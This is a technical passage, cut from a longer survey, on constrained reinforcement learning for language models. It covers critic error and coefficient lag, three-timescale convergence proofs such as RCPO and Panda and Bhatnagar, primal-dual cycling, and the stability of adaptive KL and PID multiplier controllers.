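where σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost in the group and σ_S is that of the combined signal. Because σ_S itself depends on λ, changing λ also changes the weight on the reward. Suppose the reward and cost are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Raising λ from 1 to 4 then doubles the cost's weight from 0.45 to 0.89 and halves the reward's from 0.89 to 0.45.

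Dividing the reward and cost by the same number only rescales the update within a group, so their ratio still reflects λ. The distortion comes from summing groups with different divisors, which gives more weight to prompts with similar responses than the Lagrangian does.

Girgis and colleagues' remedy is to standardize the reward and cost separately before combining them. This removes the shared divisor, but it makes the penalty for a violation depend on how common violations are. If one response in 16 violates a constraint, σ_C is 0.24, compared with 0.5 if half do. For the same λ and spread of rewards, the rare violation is therefore penalized about twice as heavily. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

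Standardizing before combining helped in practice. In a small grid world with two constraints, each allowing a 1% violation rate, combining first drove both violation rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers stayed small. Standardizing first let the rates rise toward their limits and gave more consistent results across five random seeds. On grade-school math problems, where the main objective was short answers and correctness was one of the constraints, standardizing first also produced more correct answers at all three model sizes.

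The same experiment included PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a learned critic:

| Model size | PPO with a critic | GRPO, combine first | GRPO, standardize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The critic-free method clearly outperformed PPO at the two smaller sizes and matched it at the largest. The methods differ in more than their baselines, so these results don't show how much of the gap came from critic error.

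### Repairing the critic

Research from 2025 and 2026 on reasoning models shows more clearly how critics fail and how to repair them. These experiments don't vary a penalty coefficient, so they show the other errors a critic can have.

Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on responses from a frozen policy. They used τ = 1 for its targets and a lower τ for the policy's advantages. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, this version of PPO solved 41.9% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In a comparison of pretraining lengths, scores after 100 steps of policy training were 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggested that overfitting might explain the drop at 150 steps.

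Using separate values of τ for the critic and the policy raised the score from 29.4% to 41.9%. This gain probably came from lowering the policy's τ to 0.99, which reduces noise, so it is weak evidence against bootstrapping in the critic's targets. The version without separate values seems to have used τ = 1 throughout, because a run with τ = 1 for both had the same scores on AIME and a science test. A policy τ of 0.95 did about as well as 0.99 (41.3%), and 0.9 did worse (34.3%).

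These results conflict with Venkatraman and colleagues' advice to use τ = 1 for both. With a reasonably accurate critic, a little bootstrapping in the policy's advantages seems worth the bias. But Yuan and colleagues set β to zero, so their critic had no coefficient lag. A mixed critic that followed a fast-moving β would have more bias, and the best τ might be closer to 1.

*VAPO* provides clearer evidence on the critic's targets. Its full method scored 60 on AIME, against 5 for ordinary PPO. Removing critic pretraining lowered the score to 11. Removing the separate τ lowered it to 33, a drop *VAPO* attributes to the final reward fading before it reached early tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, says that *VAPO* includes a KL penalty in the token rewards, but *VAPO*'s training details don't list a coefficient.

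*VAPO* also adjusts the policy's τ to the response length l:

τ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

The rule gives τ = 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Without this adjustment, the score was 45. The rule would also reduce the effect of coefficient lag in a mixed critic. For a penalty 100 tokens ahead, the critic's outdated coefficient has a weight of 99% at τ = 0.95, 87% at 0.98 and 18% at 0.998.

*VAPO* set the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's to help the critic keep pace, whereas Safe RLHF's critics had a lower rate than the policy. A higher rate may not be enough if the critic generalizes poorly. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that an ordinary critic became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point. A generative critic, which produces its estimate as text, was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary critic on problems like those in training, but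 its squared error was less than half as large on harder AIME problems.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines τ = 1 targets with a length-dependent τ for the policy, and limits the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. With one response per prompt, the method matched or outperformed group-based methods, though it needed extra memory and computation for the critic. Using this limit with an adaptive penalty would be a reason to choose separate critics for r and C, because the range of r − λC changes whenever λ does, while the ranges of r and C stay the same.

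A critic can fit its training data well and still have the wrong target. Some recipes discard responses that reach the length limit, because their rewards are noisy. Zhou and colleagues show that discarding them from the critic's data as well makes the critic predict the average reward of completed responses only. If half the responses are completed with an average reward of 0.8, and the rest score zero, the correct value is 0.4, but the critic learns 0.8. An average completed response then has an advantage of zero, so training does not push the policy to finish. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way, the reward for completed responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

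The EasyPPO method discards unfinished responses from the policy's data but not from the critic's. It also gives prompts with noisy returns less weight in the critic's loss, and trains the critic on smaller minibatches so that clipping an extreme gradient affects fewer responses. On a coding benchmark, none of three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of three runs that changed only the filtering did. In single runs on coding, mathematics and search tasks, EasyPPO's best scores were 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points above ordinary PPO's on a 100-point scale.

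Developers can also stop using a critic when it does more harm than good. *EVPO* (2026) decides this at each training step from the explained variance, which is usually defined as

1 − (variance of return minus prediction) / (variance of return)

When the critic's explained variance is negative, subtracting its prediction makes the advantages noisier than subtracting the batch average would, so *EVPO* uses the batch average for that step. On four tasks, *EVPO* outperformed both always using the critic and always using the batch average, but it still has to keep the critic in memory.

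Explained variance is a poor detector of coefficient lag, however. If a rise in β makes every prediction too high by 0.15, the variance of the errors stays the same, and so does the explained variance. It can also be high after a failure, as in one of Zhou and colleagues' comparison runs, where it approached its maximum of 1 only after the policy had collapsed. To detect coefficient lag, a developer would need to track the average difference between predicted and observed returns, preferably by position in the response.

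## Guarantees when critic, policy and coefficient all learn

Even without coefficient lag, training converges only if the policy and the coefficient both settle. When the critic, policy and coefficient all learn, convergence proofs extend the two-timescale theorem to three timescales. Most have the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the coefficient slowest.

### Why the coefficient moves last

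The critic learns fastest, the policy second and the coefficient λ slowest, because each update depends on different information. The critic only has to evaluate the current policy. The policy update requires accurate advantages for the current policy and coefficient, so the critic must already have adjusted to both. The coefficient update requires the cost of the policy that the current λ leads to, so the policy must have adjusted to λ as well. If it hasn't, λ keeps rising in response to harm that the policy is already learning to avoid, and overshoots.

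Like two-timescale methods, three-timescale methods replace nested loops with separate step sizes, here a_n (critic), b_n (policy) and c_n (coefficient). Each must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and in addition

b_n/a_n → 0 and c_n/b_n → 0

With step sizes a_n = n^(−0.6), b_n = n^(−0.8) and c_n = 1/n, b_n is 25% of a_n after 1,000 updates and 6% after a million, and c_n is the same fraction of b_n. All three exponents must lie between 1/2 and 1, so the step sizes separate more slowly than with two learners.

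The proof then has three steps, one for each speed:

1. While the critic learns, the policy weights θ and the coefficient λ hardly move. The critic's target is nearly fixed, so the critic converges to the right values for that θ and λ.
2. While the policy learns, the critic is already accurate and λ hardly moves. The policy climbs the gradient of the Lagrangian, dθ/dt = ∇_θ L(θ, λ), to a resting point θ(λ).
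3. While the coefficient learns, the other two are at rest. It follows dλ/dt = E[C] − d, where E[C] is the average cost under θ(λ) and λ stays at or above zero.

The coefficient's update ignores how the policy will respond to it, and the envelope theorem from economics explains why this does no harm. Let g(λ) = L(θ(λ), λ). By the chain rule,

g′(λ) = ∂L/∂λ + ∇_θ L · dθ(λ)/dλ

The policy's gradient is zero at a resting point, so the last term vanishes, leaving −(E[C] − d), the slope that dual ascent follows downward. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, combined this theorem with multi-speed stochastic approximation to analyze the first actor–critic algorithm for constrained problems.

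For a mixed critic, the argument implies that coefficient lag tends to zero. Each update moves the critic's target by an amount proportional to c_n, and the critic then closes a fraction of the gap proportional to a_n, so the lag is proportional to c_n/a_n. With the exponents above, this ratio is 0.06 after 1,000 updates and 0.004 after a million.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

RCPO, the 2018 algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, applies this scheme with a mixed critic. The critic learns the discounted value of the reward minus λ times a per-step penalty, and the policy learns from that critic. After each episode, the algorithm measures the constrained cost C itself and updates

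λ ← λ + c_n (C − d), clipped to the range from 0 to λ_max

The penalty used to train the policy can therefore differ from the quantity that the constraint limits. This is useful because a bootstrapping critic can only learn quantities that satisfy a recursion from one state to the next. The average torque of a robot's motors over an episode doesn't satisfy one, but a discounted sum does, so RCPO trains the policy on discounted torque and adjusts λ according to average torque.

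The main theorem assumes that values are bounded for every policy, the step sizes satisfy the conditions above, and every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the real constraint. Under these assumptions, the critic, policy and λ converge with probability one to a fixed point that satisfies that constraint.

The assumption about local minima makes the fixed point feasible. As long as the policy violates the constraint, λ grows. Eventually the penalty outweighs the reward, and the policy descends toward a local minimum of the penalty. If every such minimum is feasible, the violation ends and λ stops growing.

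Discounting can break this assumption. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away has a weight of only 0.7%, so a robot could lower its discounted torque by postponing effort, without lowering its average torque. Language-model training usually has no discounting, and there the guiding penalty and the constrained cost can be the same. The assumption can still fail if training gets stuck. If the limit is −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, and the policy settles on a stock refusal with a cost of −1 that no small change improves, λ would keep growing but the cost would never reach the limit. A limit on drift is safer because, if the policy can be any distribution, the KL divergence has a single minimum, the reference policy, which satisfies every positive limit.

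Tessler and colleagues also note that if the assumption fails, the algorithm may settle at an infeasible point. The constraint then acts only as a regularizer with weight at most λ_max.

Even when the assumption holds, λ may grow forever, as in the earlier two-response example with a cost limit of zero. The theorem does not assume Slater's condition, which would rule this case out.

The guarantee also does little to ensure that the policy is good. A robot can satisfy a torque limit by applying no torque, and a language model may satisfy a harm limit by refusing every request. Either policy could be the fixed point. Tessler and colleagues note that stricter assumptions, such as convexity, could guarantee the best feasible policy, but that real constraints do not meet them.

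### Is there one resting policy for each coefficient?

The two-timescale theorem assumes a unique resting point, so the policy must have a single resting point θ(λ) for each λ. The proof in RCPO's appendix calls θ(λ) "the limiting point" of the policy updates without showing that there is only one. In its last step, the proof also infers that λ converges because the policy does, whereas the theorem first establishes that the slow variable, here λ, converges.

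A small example shows that the gap matters. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the policy makes each one risky with the same probability p. The reward is 1 if both are risky and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the fraction of risky tokens. The average reward is then p² and the average cost is p. Let the cost limit be 0.5, and keep p between 0.02 and 0.98 by clipping the policy's weight, as RCPO does. The Lagrangian is

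L = p² − λ(p − 0.5)

Its slope in p is 2p − λ, so p rises when p > λ/2 and falls when p < λ/2. For any λ between 0.04 and 1.96, the policy can therefore settle at either end of its range.

If training starts at p = 0.98, the cost exceeds the limit and λ rises. p stays at 0.98 until λ passes 1.96, then falls to 0.02. The cost is then below the limit, so λ falls until it passes 0.04, and p climbs back to 0.98. Because the coefficient's step sizes sum to infinity, this cycle never ends, and slowing λ only makes each cycle longer.

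The example satisfies every assumption that Tessler and colleagues state. Values are bounded, λ stays bounded, and the only local minimum of the cost, p = 0.02, is feasible. Their theorem therefore needs uniqueness as an additional assumption.

In the two-token example, the best feasible policy is p = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1. But at that λ, p = 0.5 is the lowest point of the Lagrangian, so gradient ascent moves away from it. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) describes the same problem. The paper minimizes costs, so its primal–dual method needs the Lagrangian to curve upward in every direction at the solution, which seldom held in numerical examples. It corrects the curvature by adding a squared penalty on the constraint violation. In the two-token example, subtracting (ρ/2)(p − 0.5)² with any ρ above 2 makes p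 = 0.5 a maximum.

A KL penalty can also restore uniqueness. If it applies to both tokens, any β above 0.25 makes the objective concave in p, leaving one resting policy for each λ. The penalty must be this strong only because both tokens share one probability. A policy that could represent every distribution over the four possible responses would have a unique optimum for any positive β, given by the earlier formula. Neural networks lie somewhere between these cases. Many different weights can produce the same policy, but this is harmless because the update to λ depends only on the cost. Problems arise when the same λ has several resting policies with different costs.

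Other proofs handle this point in different ways:

- Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, whose proof RCPO's follows in outline, let the policy approach a set of local optima for each λ. They conclude that training reaches a local saddle point that meets their limit on the variance of returns. A set is more realistic than a single point, but the equation for λ still needs the cost of one particular policy in it.
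- *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves uniqueness for a regularized problem in which the reward is strictly concave in the action and the environment is linear. Text generation has no comparable structure.
- Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, assume outright that each multiplier has one resting policy and that this policy changes continuously.
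- *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) shows that the policy converges to a set of stationary points and then treats it as being at a single equilibrium, so the gap is still present in recent work.

RCPO's mixed critic also differs from the critics in the proof RCPO follows, because its target changes with λ. RCPO's proof therefore requires that target to change smoothly with λ. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's proof does not have this requirement, because their critics estimate the return and the squared return separately, and λ enters only when the policy update combines the estimates.

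Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved that their algorithm converges almost surely to a locally optimal solution. It approximates the values of states with a limited number of parameters, whereas Borkar's 2005 algorithm stored a separate value for every state, which is impossible for text. In a test on routing jobs through a network of queues, Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan's algorithm converged to a point that met the limits on average queue length.

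### Global optima

A few results guarantee the best feasible policy, but they require a simpler setting or more computation. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) covers problems with finitely many states and actions. Even in this setting, the constrained problem is not concave in the policy, but under Slater's condition it has no duality gap, meaning the lowest value of g(λ) equals the best objective any feasible policy can reach.

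This fact also limits how large the right multiplier can be. Suppose some policy keeps its average cost below the limit by a margin ξ, and its objective is Δ lower than that of the best feasible policy. At the right multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian of the safe policy cannot exceed the optimum, which gives

λ* ≤ Δ/ξ

If always refusing lowers reward by 2 points and keeps the harm score 0.5 below the limit, λ* is at most 4. A cap of 5, as in the Safe RLHF run script, would then not change the solution.

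*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) returns to nested loops. For every policy update, it runs an inner loop that trains a reward critic and a cost critic, resetting both to the same initial weights each time. Resetting prevents critic error from carrying over from an older policy or coefficient, but it also discards everything the critics had learned. Retraining a language model's critic this way would take a lot of compute.

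### How fast three learners settle

Almost sure convergence gives no indication of how long training takes. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic*, derived the first rates for this kind of algorithm with an approximate critic. They studied a process that runs forever, with limits on long-run average costs, and made these assumptions:

- The critic is a linear function of fixed features, with an approximation error of at most ε_app.
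- For every policy, the critic has one resting point and a minimum rate of return to it.
- The process forgets its starting state exponentially fast.
- The gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly with the weights.
- Costs are bounded, and clipping keeps each multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum.

They use a mixed critic and prove the smoothness that RCPO's proof needs. Changing a multiplier moves the point where the critic settles by at most a constant times the change. The constant grows with the number of constraints and the size of the costs, and shrinks as the critic's minimum rate of return to that point rises.

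Let the steps of critic, policy and coefficient be proportional to n^(−u), n^(−v) and n^(−w), with u < v < w ≤ 1. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the smallest expected squared policy gradient in the first t updates is at most of order

ε_app + t^(−u) + t^(−2(v−u)) + t^(−(w−v))

The t^(−u) term is noise in the critic. The next term represents policy drift and is the squared ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's. It is the same lag term as in the two-timescale bounds. The last term is the ratio of the coefficient's step size to the policy's. It arises because every change in λ alters the objective that the policy is maximizing and can undo some of its progress.

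The best choice makes the three terms shrink equally fast. With w = 1, this requires u = 1 − v = 2(v − u), which gives u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. The bound then falls toward its floor at a rate of t^(−0.4), so bringing it within a distance ε of the floor takes about ε^(−2.5) samples. Reducing that distance tenfold takes about 316 times as many samples.

Two-timescale methods without a multiplier have the same sample complexity, so Panda and Bhatnagar conclude that constraints do not slow learning by this measure. With their step-size exponents, coefficient lag adds a tracking-error term equal to the squared ratio of the coefficient's step to the critic's, which is t^(−1.2). After 10,000 updates, with all constants set to 1, this term is 0.00002, while the policy-drift term is 0.025. With these step sizes, a moving coefficient disturbs the policy's progress far more than it disturbs the critic,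 and separate critics would not remove the effect on the policy.

The guarantee applies to the best policy found at any point in the run, not the last one, and finding that policy would require measuring gradients throughout. It also covers only the policy's gradient at the current value of λ, so it doesn't show that λ converges or that the policy meets the constraint. In the two-token example, the policy is close to a resting point for most of each cycle, so its gradient can be small even though λ never settles.

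The step sizes that give the best rate do not satisfy the conditions for almost sure convergence, because with u = 0.4 the squared critic step sizes are proportional to n^(−0.8) and their sum is infinite. Raising u just above 0.5 fixes this, but then the best choice of v is about 2/3 and the bound becomes slightly more than ε^(−3) samples. Reducing ε tenfold would take over 1,000 times as many samples, instead of 316 times.

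The critic also has an unusually demanding role in these theorems, because its targets and the policy's advantages both use one-step bootstrapping (τ = 0), so its errors pass directly into the policy update. At τ = 1, a slow critic adds noise but no first-order bias, and only the timescale ordering of the policy and the coefficient still matters. RCPO's preliminary theorem covers this simpler case, using observed returns instead of a critic, but it has the same uniqueness gap.

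### A critic slower than the policy

Critic–actor methods reverse the usual order, in which the critic learns faster than the policy. The usual order imitates policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates a policy fully before improving it. When the policy is faster, it adapts almost completely to the critic's current predictions, and the critic then moves a small step toward the values that this policy produces. This imitates value iteration, also a classical method, which improves the value estimates directly and always acts on the latest ones.

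Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, analyzed this order both without constraints and with a moving multiplier. In the constrained version, the policy is fastest, a mixed linear critic comes next and the multiplier is slowest. The policy uses the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the weights affect the output probabilities. The step sizes are proportional to

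√(ln(n+1)) / (1+n)^u for the policy, 1/(1+n)^u for the critic, and 1/(1+n)^w for the multiplier

With u = 0.5 and w = 1, the critic's average squared error falls roughly as t^(−0.5), so reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−2) samples. This improves on the ε^(−2.5) of the 2023 result because the policy and critic no longer need different powers of n.

The logarithm formally puts the policy on a faster timescale than the critic, but the ratio of their step sizes grows very slowly. With equal constants, the policy's step is 2.6 times the critic's after 1,000 updates and 3.7 times after a million. The ratio would reach 10 only after about 10^43 updates. In any real run, the policy and critic therefore move at nearly the same speed, and the separation matters only in the limit.

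Panda and Bhatnagar argue that this separation makes their method asymptotically stable, unlike methods with a fixed step ratio. But u = 0.5 again violates the Robbins–Monro conditions, because the sum of the squared step sizes is infinite. A value slightly above 0.5 satisfies them with a small loss of speed.

One assumption in both papers is also too strong as written. To keep the natural gradient under control, it requires that

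xᵀ Ψ Ψᵀ x ≥ K |x|²

for some fixed K > 0, every vector x and every single state and action, where Ψ is the gradient of that action's log-probability. With two or more weights, some nonzero x is at right angles to Ψ, and the left side is then zero. The assumption can therefore hold only for a policy with one weight. The algorithm actually uses a running average of ΨΨᵀ over many samples, which can satisfy such a bound if the samples are varied enough, but that would need its own proof.

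In tests with ten random seeds, the constrained method earned the highest reward on two of three simulated safety tasks and met the cost limit on all three. Unlike the theory, these tests used neural networks.

### A fixed ratio between critic and policy

Two other results remove the speed separation between critic and policy. Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, use step sizes of 1/√t for the critic and κ/√t for the policy, with κ constant. They note that practitioners almost always use small, fixed step sizes for both, and say they know of no one who makes the policy's step size shrink faster than the critic's.

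Without separate speeds, the proof can't assume that the critic is accurate while the policy learns. It has to bound both errors together. In simplified form, let z be the critic's error and x the policy's, and suppose that

z ≤ A + g₁x and x ≤ B + g₂z

where A and B come from noise and the starting point. Substituting one into the other gives

z ≤ (A + g₁B) / (1 − g₁g₂)

provided that g₁g₂ is below 1. This is the idea behind the small-gain theorem from control engineering. Errors can circulate between the two learners without growing if each round trip shrinks them. At g₁g₂ = 0.5, the feedback doubles the bound, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. A smaller κ lowers g₁, because the critic's target then moves less per update.

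The proof needs a nonlinear version. A small true gradient does not guarantee a slowly moving target, because a policy near a stationary point can still move a long way if the critic is wrong. For a critic that can represent the true values, Olshevsky and Gharesifard find that the average squared gradient over the second half of the run falls below ε after about μ^(−2)ε^(−2) samples. Here μ measures how strongly learning pulls the critic toward its target, so halving μ quadruples the number of samples needed.

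Their samples are independent draws from the long-run distribution of states. Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, allow consecutive, correlated samples from one continuing run and infinitely many states. They fix the step sizes in advance at 1/√T for the critic and κ/√T for the policy, where T is the planned number of updates. If κ is below a threshold, the errors shrink at nearly the same rate as before. The threshold depends on constants of the problem that a developer would not normally know, so the theorem proves that a safe ratio exists but does not give a usable value for it.

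Panda and Bhatnagar object that such methods lack asymptotic stability, but this means that researchers have not proved the methods stable, not that the methods diverge. Chen and Zhao clip the critic to keep it bounded, and their bound applies to runs of finite length, which is what training needs.

Neither fixed-ratio result includes a moving multiplier, and adding one at the same speed would be a substantial extension. Both proofs sum the policy's improvements on an objective that stays fixed throughout the run. A moving λ changes the objective, which contributes the ratio c/b to the 2023 bound of Panda and Bhatnagar, and that term never shrinks if c/b is constant. Even the critic–actor result uses a ratio c/b that falls as n^(−0.5). These methods therefore relax the timescale order of critic and policy but keep the coefficient slow. Optimistic primal–dual methods instead change the updates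 themselves.

In the table, ">" means "learns faster than".

| Result | Order of speeds | Critic | Policy class | What converges | Moving coefficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar | Critic > policy > coefficient | Lookup table | Lookup table | The whole system, asymptotically | Yes |
| Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan | Critic > policy > coefficient | Function approximation | Parametrized | Almost surely, to a local optimum | Yes |
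| Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh | Critic > policy > coefficient | Linear, separate | Parametrized | To a local saddle point | Yes |
| Tessler and colleagues | Critic > policy > coefficient | Mixed | Parametrized, including neural networks | Almost surely, to a feasible fixed point, if resting policies are unique | Yes |
| *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* | Inner critic loop for each policy update | Separate | Parametrized | To the global optimum | Yes |
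| Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) | Critic > policy > coefficient | Linear, mixed | Smooth | Best policy gradient of the run, about ε^(−2.5) samples | It moves, but the rate does not cover its convergence |
| Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) | Policy > critic > coefficient | Linear, mixed | Smooth, natural gradient | Average critic and policy errors, about ε^(−2) samples | It moves, but the rate does not cover its convergence |
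| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | Fixed ratio of critic to policy | Linear | Smooth | Average policy gradient and critic error, about ε^(−2) samples | No |
| Chen and Zhao | Fixed ratio of critic to policy | Linear | Smooth | Average policy gradient and critic error, about ε^(−2) samples | No |

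## When the coefficient and the policy chase each other

Training can oscillate even when the critic is perfectly accurate, because the oscillation doesn't depend on value estimates. Suppose the average cost is above its limit, so the multiplier rises. The policy responds and the cost falls, but the multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. The multiplier is then at its peak, so it pushes the cost well below the limit. It also comes down too late, so the cost rises above the limit again and the cycle repeats.

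### Cycling around a saddle point

Without a KL penalty, the average reward and the average cost are both linear in the response probabilities. In the two-response example with a cost limit of 0.15, let P be the probability of the fuller response. The Lagrangian is P − λ(P − 0.15), and its saddle point is P = 0.15, λ = 1. With x = P − 0.15 and y = λ − 1, gradient steps on P and λ become

x ← x − b y and y ← y + c x

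This problem is bilinear because the Lagrangian depends on x and y only through their product. Gidel, Berard and colleagues analyzed these updates with the same step size η for both variables in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). If both updates use the old values, the squared distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of 1 + η² with each update. With η = 0.1, x and y circle the saddle point once in 63 updates and end 37% farther from it.

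If y instead uses the new x, the distance stays bounded, but the two variables circle forever. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) found the same cycling in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), alternating updates stay bounded for any step size up to a limit set by the coupling strength, whereas simultaneous updates diverge at every step size. TRL's old trainer effectively made simultaneous updates, because it adjusted β using the divergence of the policy that had generated the batch.

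### How a fixed KL penalty damps the cycle

A KL penalty with a fixed weight gives the policy a single best response to each λ. Suppose that the policy closes a fraction p of its distance to that optimum per update. As Chittepu and colleagues calculated, the optimal policy's cost falls by V/β per unit of λ, where V is the variance of the cost. Near the saddle point, the excess cost x and the multiplier's deviation y then follow

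x ← (1 − p) x − p (V/β) y and y ← y + c x

When these updates oscillate, the squared size of the swings changes by a factor of 1 − p + pcV/β each time. The swings therefore die out if

c < β/V

In the two-response example, V is 0.1275, so the multiplier's step can be as large as 7.8 at β = 1 but only 0.78 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the maximum step does too, and the undamped cycle returns.

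*Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (Du and Hu, 2018) supports this picture. It proves that plain simultaneous updates converge at a geometric rate if one side of the problem is strongly curved, the other is at least convex, and the coupling between them has full rank. The KL penalty supplies the curvature on the policy's side. With one constraint, full rank only requires that a change in the policy can change the cost. The theorem assumes smooth functions and unbounded variables, so it doesn't cover probabilities near zero or the rule that λ can't be negative. It also requires step sizes that depend on constants a developer may not know.

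Li and colleagues argue that the last iterate of plain primal–dual methods (the final policy and multiplier, as opposed to their averages over training) may fail to converge even when the objective is strongly concave in the policy. That is true for large steps, but with a fixed KL penalty and a multiplier that updates slowly enough, the last iterate can converge.

### A linear model of the KL controller

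When the adaptive coefficient is β, the strength of the damping changes with it. The following linear model is a simplified calculation, not a published result.

If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy for a given β raises the average reward by σ²/β. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = σ² / (2β²)

A 1% rise in β therefore lowers the optimal divergence by about 2%. With σ = 1 and a target of 6 nats, the controller should settle at β ≈ 0.29.

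Let z be the relative deviation of the divergence from its target and u the relative deviation of β from its resting value. If the policy closes a fraction p of its remaining distance per batch, and the controller of Ziegler and colleagues has gain K, small deviations follow

z ← (1 − p) z − 2p u and u ← u + K z

These updates oscillate when p is below 8K. The squared size of the swings changes by a factor of 1 − p + 2pK per batch, so they die out if K is below 1/2. The published gain of 0.1 is well below this limit, but the swings can still last a long time. The table assumes p = 0.02, which means the policy takes 34 batches to close half the distance.

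| Gain K | Period in batches | Share of a deviation that returns with opposite sign half a period later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 95% |
| 0.1 (Ziegler and colleagues) | 100 | 67% |
| 0.0128 (TRL's old defaults) | 306 | 22% |
| 0.0025 | No oscillation | None |

At the published gain, a divergence 10% above target is followed about 50 batches later by one nearly 7% below it. The swings halve in size every 86 batches, so a single disturbance fades within a run of 1,950 batches, but noise in the measured divergence keeps starting new swings.

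The limit of 1/2 comes from the one-batch delay in simultaneous updates. If the controller measured the divergence after the policy update, this model would be stable at much higher gains. The delay makes little difference at K = 0.1, where 60% of a deviation would still return.

### Adding a lagging critic

A mixed critic adds another delay, because it has to learn each new β. Let the critic close a fraction q of its coefficient lag per batch, and let w be the share of the penalty signal that the policy update takes from observed rewards. The rest comes through the critic at its outdated coefficient. For small rates, the three-variable system is stable if

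2K [q − w (p + q)] < q (p + q)

If w is at least q/(p + q), the left side is zero or negative, so every gain is stable as long as the rates are small enough for the one-batch delay not to matter. If w = 0, K must be below (p + q)/2 for stability.

With p = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the limit on the gain at w = 0 is 0.06, or about 0.05 calculated batch by batch. The published gain of 0.1 is above this limit, so stability depends on w. Under GAE, a penalty k tokens ahead enters the update at the current coefficient with weight τ^k. Averaging this weight over all pairs of tokens in a 24-token response gives w ≈ 0.7 at τ = 0.95. The original text-continuation setup is therefore stable in this model, though 84% of a deviation returns half a cycle later.

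With a 1,000-token response and the same τ, w is only about 0.04, and the swings grow by roughly 80% per 113-batch cycle. Setting τ = 1, or using separate critics and combining them with the current β, makes w equal to 1 and restores stability. A critic error that only delayed the penalty in the earlier calculation can therefore destabilize training once the coefficient responds to the policy.

### Clipping and the limits of the model

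The controller clips the relative error at ±0.2, which stops the swings from growing indefinitely. Beyond that limit, a larger error produces no larger correction, so the controller's effective gain falls as the swings grow. Small swings grow and very large ones shrink, so training settles into a cycle of intermediate size.

In the 1,000-token example, the swings stop growing when the effective gain falls from 0.1 to about 0.055. With a target of 6 nats, the divergence then cycles between roughly 4 and 9 nats every 145 batches. The average can look close to the target throughout, but the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops.

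These figures assume that rewards are exactly normal and that a language model closes the same fraction of its distance on every batch, neither of which is true in practice. The mathematical model also leaves out PPO's clipping, the optimizer's momentum and the critic's policy drift. Its most useful prediction is that stability depends on the relative sizes of K, p and q, which a developer could measure in a short test. Changing β by 10% and then holding it fixed would show how quickly the policy's divergence and the critic's predictions adjust.

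### Slowing the coefficient

The simplest remedy is to update the coefficient more slowly. In the linear model with an accurate critic, K = p/8 is the largest gain that avoids oscillation, and a much smaller gain only slows the correction. At p = 0.02 and K = 0.001, a deviation takes about 300 batches to halve.

Stooke and colleagues point out that, for a safety constraint, a slow multiplier may allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect. In their tests on simulated robots, a faster multiplier reduced the size and period of the cost oscillations until they disappeared. The linear model explains part of this, because a higher gain corrects a deviation before it grows large. But the fastest setting also lowered the reward. The multiplier swung between extremes from one iteration to the next, which gave the policy little chance to learn the task.

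### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues describe the usual multiplier as integral control, because λ is the sum of past violations. When cost and multiplier oscillate, λ runs a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They added two faster terms to make a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × sum of violations + K_D × latest rise in cost)

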